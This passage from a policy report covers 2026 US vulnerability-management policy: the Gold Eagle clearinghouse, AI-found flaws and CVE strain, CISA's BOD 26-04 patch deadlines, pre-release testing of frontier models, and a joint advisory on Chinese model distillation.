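The 217 fixes are about 4% of the flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The true share is probably higher. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings while the ledger showed only 202. Anthropic had also added 4,613 entries since then, so many maintainers had not had long to respond. But even if the real number of fixes were double, more than nine in ten reported flaws would remain unfixed.

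Checking possible flaws also takes people. Anthropic said on 8 October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By 6 November he had analysed 34 of them. He had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

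Delay also wastes work. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. US officials use "deconflict" to mean avoiding this sort of overlap. For example, if three banks plan to scan the same open-source library, a coordinator could ask two of them to scan something else.

Some overlap between searches is useful, however, because a second search may find flaws that the first missed. In DARPA's 2025 contest, seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, but the best of them proved only 43. It is therefore safer for a coordinator to remove duplicate reports than to allow only one search of each program.

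### Section 2 of the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 2 gave tasks to six officials and bodies.

| Responsible | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of national security systems | 30 days |
| Secretary of Defense | Prioritise the defence of the department's own systems | 30 days |
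| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian systems and widen access to AI defences | 30 days |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Form the clearinghouse | 30 days |
| Director of the Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for developing AI that detects vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |

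CISA's task under the order included helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, with access to frontier models "where appropriate". The same paragraph of the order led to CISA's directive on patching. Section 3 separately covered the voluntary testing of new models before release.

The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA when forming the clearinghouse. Its duties are to coordinate scans, find and validate flaws, set priorities for repair and distribute patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything.

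Section 2 provides no new funding for any of this. Its one paragraph on funding concerns existing grant programmes that could support better detection, although detection was the step AI had already made fast.

The Treasury's 30 days ran out on 2 July. In a CyberScoop opinion piece the following week, the writer worried that the government would create something that "functions like a committee" and stalls when the difficult work begins.

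### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The government announced Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury manages it, and CISA and the Defense Department contribute, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Open-source groups and infrastructure companies also take part, but officials did not name them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it would join.

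Reports go through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts it and CISA sponsors it, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The institute also runs the CERT Coordination Center, which has long helped finders and suppliers deal with each other. VINCE was already CISA's main tool for this work, though some early coverage called it "VINTS" and described it as new. Gold Eagle adds software for handling AI reports in bulk.

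CISA explained the arrangement in a fact sheet on 14 August, summarised in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). If a power company uses a model to search an open-source library and finds 200 possible flaws, Gold Eagle takes in the reports, helps validate them and looks for duplicates. Reports that meet the rules for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. The CERT Coordination Center can then contact the library's maintainers privately, as it would about a flaw a person had found. Once the maintainers have a patch, the clearinghouse is supposed to notify the companies and agencies that need to install it.

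Official accounts differ about who ranks the reported flaws. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and prioritise reports before the coordination centre saw them, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior White House official instead described a team of industry and government engineers who would "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws. Both accounts could be true if software produces a first ranking and the engineers correct it. Officials do not appear to have published the ranking criteria or the number of engineers.

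The same official said participants would also use Mythos and other closed models to search for flaws. The clearinghouse will therefore add to the number of reports it has to sort.

A central ranking is more useful to the maintainers who repair flaws than to the people who install the patches. Maintainers need to know which flaw to repair first, and the government may know which ones foreign hackers would want. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argued in the firm's *Gold Eagle* that no central body could set one order of patches that would be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A flaw in a printing service may matter little to the bank but a lot to a hospital that prints its medication labels.

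Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which is again close to expiring. The senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, wanted stronger protection for companies that report their own flaws, especially flaws with no fix (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, from GovCIO Media & Research).

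### No published results

The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities by the day of its launch. Since then, neither the White House nor CISA appears to have published a count of reports received, flaws confirmed or patches issued. A senior official told reporters at the launch that AI had brought a "step function change" in the scale of vulnerability discovery, but gave no figures.

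From the start, Moussouris had wanted the government to record, before and after the launch, how many flaws got fixed, how long the fixes took and how often the same bugs came back. Otherwise, she wrote, "nobody will know if it helped." These totals would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them. The share of reports that are duplicates would also be worth publishing, because it would show how much overlap there was to remove.

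### The strain on the CVE system

Every flaw that Gold Eagle helps to make public needs a CVE number, and the system that assigns them nearly lost its funding in 2025. MITRE's contract to run the system was due to end on 16 April, and CISA extended it only at the last moment. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* described the scare as a "fire drill" that got lawmakers' attention. Members of Congress want to secure the programme in law, but officials warned in August 2026 that rigid rules could stop it from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law could secure the money without prescribing how staff write each entry.

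The CVE system published 48,171 entries in 2025, or about 132 a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cited researcher Jerry Gamblin's forecast of 70,135 for 2026, or 192 a day. In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had forecast about 50,000.

As far as the credits show, AI explains only part of this growth. Garrity's count of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery equals 1.5% of the entries Gamblin forecast. The real share must be larger, because finders don't always mention that they used AI. Most of the thousands of flaws that Glasswing has found do not have CVE numbers yet. If maintainers confirm even half of them, much of the extra work for the CVE system is still to come.

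CISA has already ended one service, the weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities it had published since 2004. It stopped at the end of September 2026, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026). The bulletin listed flaws with their severity scores, and at nearly 200 entries a day, few people could have read it all. CISA now wants organisations to decide what to patch according to risk.

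The organisations that assign CVE numbers are called CVE Numbering Authorities. There were more than 460 of them in September 2025, when CISA announced that the CVE programme would move from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". Most are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. In 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA called for AI companies to join them.

Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on 28 July, but only for software it develops, maintains or distributes, as Callahan reported. It therefore cannot assign CVE numbers to the flaws Claude finds in other people's code, which are the ones causing the strain. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a special role for AI companies that find large numbers of flaws, because the existing process was not designed for so many. Companies in the pilot would still have to follow the ordinary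 rules.

Letting AI companies assign CVE numbers to their own findings would remove a queue, but it could also spread their mistakes. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. If Claude's ratings went straight into CVE entries, thousands of security teams would rush to patch flaws that could wait. The pilot would be safer if maintainers had to confirm a flaw and its severity before an AI company published the entry.

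### Europe's database

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the EU's own vulnerability database in May 2025. This was a month after the American funding scare, but a 2022 EU directive had already required the database. The database gives each flaw a European number and collects information about exploitation and available fixes.

The database relies on CVE identifiers, DiMolfetta reported, so Europe still depends on the American system. If MITRE stopped issuing them, ENISA would lose the common label that lets it match a supplier's notice with a researcher's report. Europe has some influence over the CVE system, since about a fifth of the numbering authorities are there.

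Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center launched a public database on 7 January 2026 for GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Organisations in the system can issue numbers without waiting for a central body, so losing one contract could not halt it. But two organisations may number the same flaw separately, and someone then has to work out that the entries match. A large increase in reports of flaws found by AI would make such duplicates more common.

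These databases mainly publish flaws that are already known, while Gold Eagle handles flaws that are still secret. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting duty is a closer European comparison. Under it, European authorities will receive some reports that a US company could keep to itself, but only about flaws that attackers have already found.

### Why the Treasury?

Many security specialists thought the government was wrong to put the Treasury in charge. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and suppliers had spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and had working relationships with CISA. The Treasury had neither those relationships nor the job of coordinating vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the government should restaff CISA, which Congress had given this role. Axios' *Trump hobbled top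 cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* had described a draft of the order as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying and warning about flaws.

The Treasury had some relevant experience. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) records that it already exchanged information about cyber threats under the 2015 law. Large banks, which the Treasury knows well, were also among the first companies to use Mythos. But sharing warnings about attacks is different from persuading a volunteer in another country to fix a bug within 90 days.

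CISA replied that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, and that Gold Eagle would supplement existing work by companies and researchers. This partly answers the objection, since experienced staff at the coordination centre still handle individual cases. It doesn't settle who decides if the Treasury wants a banking flaw fixed first and CISA is more worried about a water plant. SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations.

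Other critics doubted that the government should run a clearinghouse at all. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argued for leaving disclosure to the industry and cited Glasswing as a model. Three private efforts to coordinate work on flaws started in mid-2026: Akrites, from the Linux Foundation; Athena, from the security firm Chainguard; and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, did not expect people to report flaws to the government first, but he saw a use for the clearinghouse when a flaw needed national coordination.

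Glasswing's later record weakens the case for relying on industry alone, because a well-funded company with a strong model still could not get most of its findings fixed. But that record does not show that Gold Eagle will do better. Moussouris noted that the clearinghouse can coordinate only its own participants, while researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. Four clearinghouses with separate lists could also add duplicates, though they are meant to remove them.

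### A store of unfixed flaws

A database of serious unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris said that attackers could target it instead of hacking a thousand organizations. She also noted that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts had been in a public code repository for six months.

Officials said at the launch that they were building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks, but did not explain how it would work. The Treasury, which is in charge of the clearinghouse, has had a breach in its own systems. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline in late November 2026 after an intruder got into part of the network, according to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026). No public report connects that breach with Gold Eagle.

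Stores of unfixed flaws would exist even without Gold Eagle. The coordination centre already held some, and Anthropic had more than 30,000 possible flaws that were not yet in its ledger. The government can control how many Gold Eagle holds at a time. If it received 50 real flaws a day and each took 90 days to fix, it would hold about 4,500. Cutting the time to 30 days would reduce that to 1,500. Faster repair would protect the database as well as the software. The clearinghouse could also delete the details of a flaw once a patch was out.

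Companies may also worry about how the government itself will use the reports, since the NSA had a say in forming the clearinghouse. Neither the order nor the launch statement bars the government from using reported flaws for spying. The government would give up little by making a public promise like the one Britain's NCSC makes about flaws that outsiders report to it, and doing so might bring in more reports.

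### Who pays for the repairs

Much of the software in question is open source, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. Officials promised them "full support", and a senior administration official said the government would do everything it could to strengthen the open-source community. The White House's plan for a joint team of engineers suggested that some of this help would be practical, but officials did not announce any specific funding or number of engineer hours.

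The coordination centre may also be short of people. Moussouris said it lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, relayed a similar objection that coordination doesn't supply the engineers companies need to install the fixes.

On 15 July, the day after the launch, CISA, the NSA, Britain's NCSC and their Dutch and Japanese counterparts issued guidance on working with outside researchers (mentioned in Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). Moussouris complained that the guidance left out the international standard for how an organisation should investigate and repair a flaw after receiving a report. She has an interest in promoting that standard, since she helped write it and her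 firm advises on such work, but the Glasswing figures support her point about where the delays are.

In August, Lorenc said worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at using models to separate real flaws from false ones. But Stenberg's results in November suggest that maintainers were still receiving plenty of bad reports. A clearinghouse that checked reports first could have spared him the 19 that were not vulnerabilities, but he would still have had to deal with the real ones. To support maintainers in that work, Moussouris wanted governments to fund them directly and make companies that profit from open-source code pay towards its upkeep.

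## Shorter deadlines for patching US government systems, 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous vulnerabilities within three days. CISA had usually allowed two weeks for flaws that attackers were exploiting. The directive also lets agencies postpone many less urgent fixes until they next upgrade the affected system.

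CISA linked the change to AI, warning in *BOD 26-04* (2026) that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. A model can compare the code before and after a patch to work out what the flaw was. CISA's Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring wrote in a blog post, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, that AI also increases the number of flaws that need patches. With more patches and less time to install them, agencies have to choose which to install first. The directive also reflects priorities in the June executive order.

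### The directives of 2019 and 2021

The new directive replaced two earlier ones. CISA (2019) issued one of them, Binding Operational Directive 19-02, in April 2019 for systems reachable from the internet. Agencies had 15 calendar days from detection to fix a critical flaw and 30 to fix a high-severity one. When an agency missed a deadline, CISA sent it a partly completed plan listing the overdue flaws. The agency then had three working days to add the reason for the delay, its interim protections and an expected completion date.

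Severity scores were a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the KEV catalog in November 2021, explains that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities, including some with medium or low scores. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in cases of grave risk. It granted no waivers, so an agency that could not patch in time had to isolate the device or remove it from the network.

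The 2021 rule gave a public web server and an internal test machine the same deadline if they had the same flaw. An exposed server with a dangerous flaw that nobody had yet exploited was covered only by the slower 2019 rule. Directive 26-04 combines the two approaches.

### Four questions and 16 combinations

An agency now sets each deadline by answering four questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, defines them as follows:

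- **Is the asset publicly exposed?** The answer is yes if untrusted people can reach the device or program through a public network.
- **Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?**
- **Can an attacker automate exploitation?** The attacker must be able to reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in.
- **Does the attacker gain total control?** Access to all the information on the system also counts as total. Anything less is partial.

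The four questions each have two possible answers, giving 16 combinations, and the table shows the deadline for each. These deadlines match those in the directive's table, which InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* reproduces.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
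| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and intrusion check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and intrusion check | 3 days | 3 days and intrusion check |

Agencies must fix any flaw that meets three or four of the conditions within three days. They have at most 14 days to fix any flaw in the KEV catalog. They can wait for the next upgrade only if the flaw is not in the catalog, the asset is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the exploit.

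The intrusion check, which CISA calls forensic triage, applies when a KEV flaw gives total control and meets at least one other condition. If a KEV flaw gives total control of an internal system but attackers cannot automate the exploit, the deadline is 14 days and the system needs no check. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a security company, wrongly extends the check to every KEV flaw that gives total control.

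### Two examples

The PHP flaws of October 2026 probably met all four conditions on a public web server. CISA added them to the KEV catalog on Monday 26 October, and anyone on the internet could reach such a server. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the flaws could let hackers take control of government web servers without a password, which suggests that a program could repeat the attack against many servers. The table therefore gives agencies three days to patch and calls for an intrusion check. CISA set the deadline for that Thursday, according to *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026).

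Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the timetable that CISA's guidance recommends for the check. The timetable is in hours, starting when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog.

| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Identify the affected systems, call in the response team and set up communications that do not rely on those systems |
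| 2–24 | Save evidence, starting with the computer's memory, then install the patch |
| 6–24 | Begin containing the affected systems |
| 24–48 | Begin looking for signs of unauthorised access, stolen data or movement to other systems |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps |

Staff save the evidence first because turning off the computer erases its memory. They need the check because a patch does not remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

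Suppose an agency prints staff badges with a program on a server that nobody can reach from the internet. A new flaw in the program gives an attacker total control, but only if an employee opens a malicious file, so the attacker cannot reliably automate the attack. The flaw is not in the KEV catalog. The agency can leave the flaw unpatched until the server's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

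A flaw's deadline can change. If CISA added the badge program's flaw to the catalog, the agency would have 14 days to fix it. If the agency also connected the server to the internet, the deadline would drop to three days and the agency would need to check for intruders.

Disconnecting a server from the internet can lengthen the deadline. For example, an unlisted flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control must then be fixed within 60 days instead of three. The PHP flaws would still require a three-day fix and a check because they meet the other three conditions.

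Postponing repairs to internal systems is risky because attackers often get in through one flaw and then use others to gain more control, as CISA explained in its guidance on the 2021 directive. The badge program's flaw could help an intruder who was already inside. CISA can shorten the deadline by adding the flaw to the KEV catalog, but only after someone has tried to exploit it somewhere. The "next upgrade" deadline also has no fixed date, and an agency may not rebuild an old system for years.

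### Vulnrichment

Three of the four answers depend only on the flaw and are the same for every agency, so CISA works them out once and publishes them through a service called Vulnrichment. An agency's software can combine these answers with the agency's record of which devices are exposed and look up the deadline.

According to the directive, CISA publishes the three answers for every CVE number. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that CISA's assessments covered only 45.8%. His employer, VulnCheck, benefits from pointing out the gap because it sells its own assessments and advertises 90% coverage. He gives no breakdown by age, and many of the missing entries may be for old flaws, but agencies run old software too. Agencies can easily check whether a flaw is in the KEV catalog, but without CISA's assessment they must judge automation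 and control themselves. Two agencies could then reach different deadlines for the same flaw on similar systems.

AI is likely to change the answer about automation more than the others. A model may be able to carry out alone an exploit that a skilled person once had to adapt for each target. If every exploit were automatable, only the two right-hand columns of the table would apply, so agencies could no longer leave any flaw until the next upgrade, and the longest deadline would be 60 days. CISA will have to update its answers as models improve, or some deadlines will be too long.

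### Evidence on patching times

Most organisations take far longer than three days. Butera and Spring cited Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover organisations in general, so they do not measure federal agencies' compliance.

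The federal figures are older and come from CISA. From November 2021 to 2023, agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of KEV flaws, counting each flaw on each device separately, with 7 million of those fixed in 2023, SecurityWeek reported. The number of KEV flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72%. These figures don't show what share of flaws agencies fixed on time. The 2021 directive required CISA to report on progress each year to the Homeland Security secretary and two White House officials, but not to the public.

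Patching times also vary widely between types of device. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* puts the average half-life of a flaw, the time it takes to fix half of the instances, at 36 days on Windows systems and 369 days on network appliances. Suppose organisations fix the same proportion of the remaining instances each day. The share they fix within three days is then:

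Windows: 1 − 2^(−3/36) ≈ 5.6%

Network appliances: 1 − 2^(−3/369) ≈ 0.6%

Agencies will probably fix urgent flaws faster than Tenable's averages, which include many flaws that nobody was rushing to fix. But network appliances include firewalls and remote-access devices, which are often exposed to the internet, so their flaws are more likely to have short deadlines.

CISA argues that agencies can cope mainly because few flaws will need such fast patching. It analysed one large civilian agency and found that only 1% of vulnerability instances had a three-day deadline, while at least 60% could wait for the next upgrade. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* presents these figures as true of federal agencies generally, but CyberScoop and Tenable both attribute them to that one agency. An agency with more public websites would probably have a larger share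 of urgent vulnerabilities.

Even at 1%, an agency with 100,000 instances would have 1,000 to fix within three days. The percentage also does not show how often urgent flaws arrive, and one a week would disrupt other work more than the same number at once. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, according to CyberScoop.

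Three days may still be too slow for some attacks. In its guidance on the 2021 directive, CISA estimated that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 50% within two days. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracked 52 high-profile flaws and found that attackers had working exploits for half of them before the flaws became public. Organisations fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. Qualys sells patching tools and selected prominent flaws, so its sample probably overstates the usual danger. But no patching deadline can prevent an attack that happens before a patch exists, and the intrusion check may be more valuable in those cases.

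CISA does not appear to have published any compliance figures since June 2026, including the number of agencies that patched PHP by the October deadline. Agencies do not have to follow the full timetable until 7 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the directive by its results. CISA has committed to regular reviews based on data, according to Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*.

### Faulty patches and missing inventories

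A short deadline leaves little time to test a patch, and a faulty patch can break a system. Weekends and holidays count toward the deadline, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), so an agency that learns of an urgent flaw on a Friday may have to fix it by Monday. The law firm Wiley called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

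Butera replied that CISA had chosen three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that deadline. He expected the longer deadlines for other flaws to free up staff, and offered CISA's help with intrusion checks. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome, reports that an agency can also disable the affected system or take it off the internet. That gives staff time to test the patch, but it may cut off a public service.

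Agencies can contact CISA about a patch that is unusually hard to install. Under the 2021 directive, CISA would also remove a flaw from the KEV catalog if the supplier's patch caused a problem worse than the flaw. Removal would not always lengthen the new deadline, because agencies have three days to fix an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control of an exposed system, even if the flaw is not in the catalog. Wiley noted that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

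Agencies also need to know which of their devices are exposed, which is the only question CISA leaves them to answer themselves. Tenable warned that an agency without a current view of its internet-facing assets could not comply. IANS Research reported that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA uses to scan their networks from outside.

The directive requires agencies to unblock those addresses immediately. Within 180 days, they must continuously identify and label every asset that people can reach from outside. Agencies that do not feed this information automatically into CISA's dashboard must send it every seven days. Agencies must also confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter (CISA, 2026). CISA's scans are a useful independent check, since an agency that overlooked an exposed server could otherwise give itself too long to patch it. But the scans cannot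 find a server whose address the agency has left off its list.

### Contractors and cloud providers

The rule covers systems that a company runs on an agency's behalf, but the agency is responsible for meeting the deadlines. A contractor's server that processes federal data is covered, while the computers the contractor uses for its own payroll generally are not. The contractor has to comply only if its contract requires it. An agency with an old contract could be responsible for getting a server patched within three days but have no right to make the contractor do it.

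Contractors can harm agencies by failing to install patches. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach.

Cloud companies face firmer requirements than agencies do through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. In response to the directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought its new vulnerability rules forward from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Companies that need more time can follow a corrective plan until 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any company that still fails to follow the rules, which could lose the company its federal customers. SecurityWeek noted that the 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, so an agency that missed one might only have to report it.

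FedRAMP's rules are stricter than the directive in that companies must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. They are more flexible about timing, since a company can miss a KEV deadline for a valid technical reason or reduce the danger temporarily before making a full repair. Agencies must follow up with uncertified cloud providers themselves, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*.

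CISA recommended the four-question method to other organisations in a later review of vulnerabilities. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates* describes that review as a baseline for the period before AI-assisted discovery becomes more widespread. Wiley worried that people would mistake the federal deadlines for a standard for every organisation.

### India's 12-hour deadline

A few days before CISA issued its directive, iThome reported that India had set a much shorter deadline, requiring companies and other organisations to fix critical flaws within 12 hours of publication. Garrity called India's measure "guidance" when speaking to CyberScoop, so it may not be as binding as iThome's wording suggests. But unlike CISA's directive, it applies to companies.

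PHP's maintainers released patches for the flaws on 21 October, and CISA's deadline for installing them was eight days later. A 12-hour limit starting at the patches' release would have expired by 22 October, before several experts found ways to exploit the flaws. But administrators would have had at most half a day to test the new versions on every affected website.

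## Protecting AI developers and containing models under test, 2026

The joint guidelines of November 2023 covered developers only in general terms, and most later guides were for organisations that use AI. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and its Five Eyes partners released another guide for these organisations on adopting AI agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision). By October, CISA and the NSA were advising the companies that build frontier models on how to contain those models during testing.

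### Section 3 of the June order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 concerns powerful models that developers have not yet released. In it, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things. The deadline was 1 August, according to Wiley Rein's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models And Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026).

One was a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed that threshold, after consulting CISA's director and others.

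The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies, which the government helps to choose.

Wiley Rein describes the period as the 30 days before release, but a release to trusted partners may come long before a public one. Under this timetable, CISA could have had Mythos Preview before Project Glasswing's members instead of two months after. However, the order offers access to "the Federal Government" without listing specific agencies.

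There is good reason to classify the tests, because public questions could end up in a model's training data and make its score overstate its ability. But outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently, and a developer has to ask whether its model passes.

Section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. That limit applies only to section 3, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers may therefore cooperate partly to avoid a similar surprise. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether the voluntary arrangement would work, because companies had unanswered questions about what they would give up and gain.

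The administration has since said it agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). It has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know whether the companies promised the full 30 days or what happens if a test goes badly. The government also does not appear to have announced which models it has designated.

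CAISSI does more of the testing than the order suggests. The order mentions only its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a body to consult, but Johnson describes CAISSI as the administration's main body for evaluating models. The NSA controls the classified threshold. CISA helps design the process but does not decide which models it covers.

CISA was also absent from a new White House AI task force, Geller (2026) reported in November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. Section 3 could face the same problem, since its trusted partners are supposed to strengthen the security of that infrastructure.

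### The September advisory on distillation

Testing a model before release does not protect it from rivals afterwards. A rival can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities from its answers, without stealing its weights. CyberInsider notes that distillation is also a legitimate technique, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share intelligence about their tactics with US companies and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

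The NSA, the FBI and CISA followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Their targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

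SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of the practice. The totals suggest large campaigns, but they are weaker evidence for the agencies' claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 100 billion tokens from American models would be less than 1% of that.

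But a small amount of data can matter a lot, because after the main stage of training, developers use much smaller sets of examples to improve particular skills. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) noted that the campaigns could give competitors valuable reasoning, coding and agentic abilities without the full cost of developing them. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese companies could easily do.

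China's foreign ministry called the April accusation "slander", according to 4o4-ai, citing Ars Technica. In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

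Distillation is a standard technique, as the Chinese officials said, but that does not address the complaint about how the companies got access. CyberScoop described the accusation as one of illegal distillation. Reuters noted that distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products. A legal case might be stronger against a company that had used false identities or evaded a block.

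thenote.app's summary of the advisory describes access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". These intermediaries make distillation hard to stop, because the developer may see only the reseller's account and not the customer behind it.

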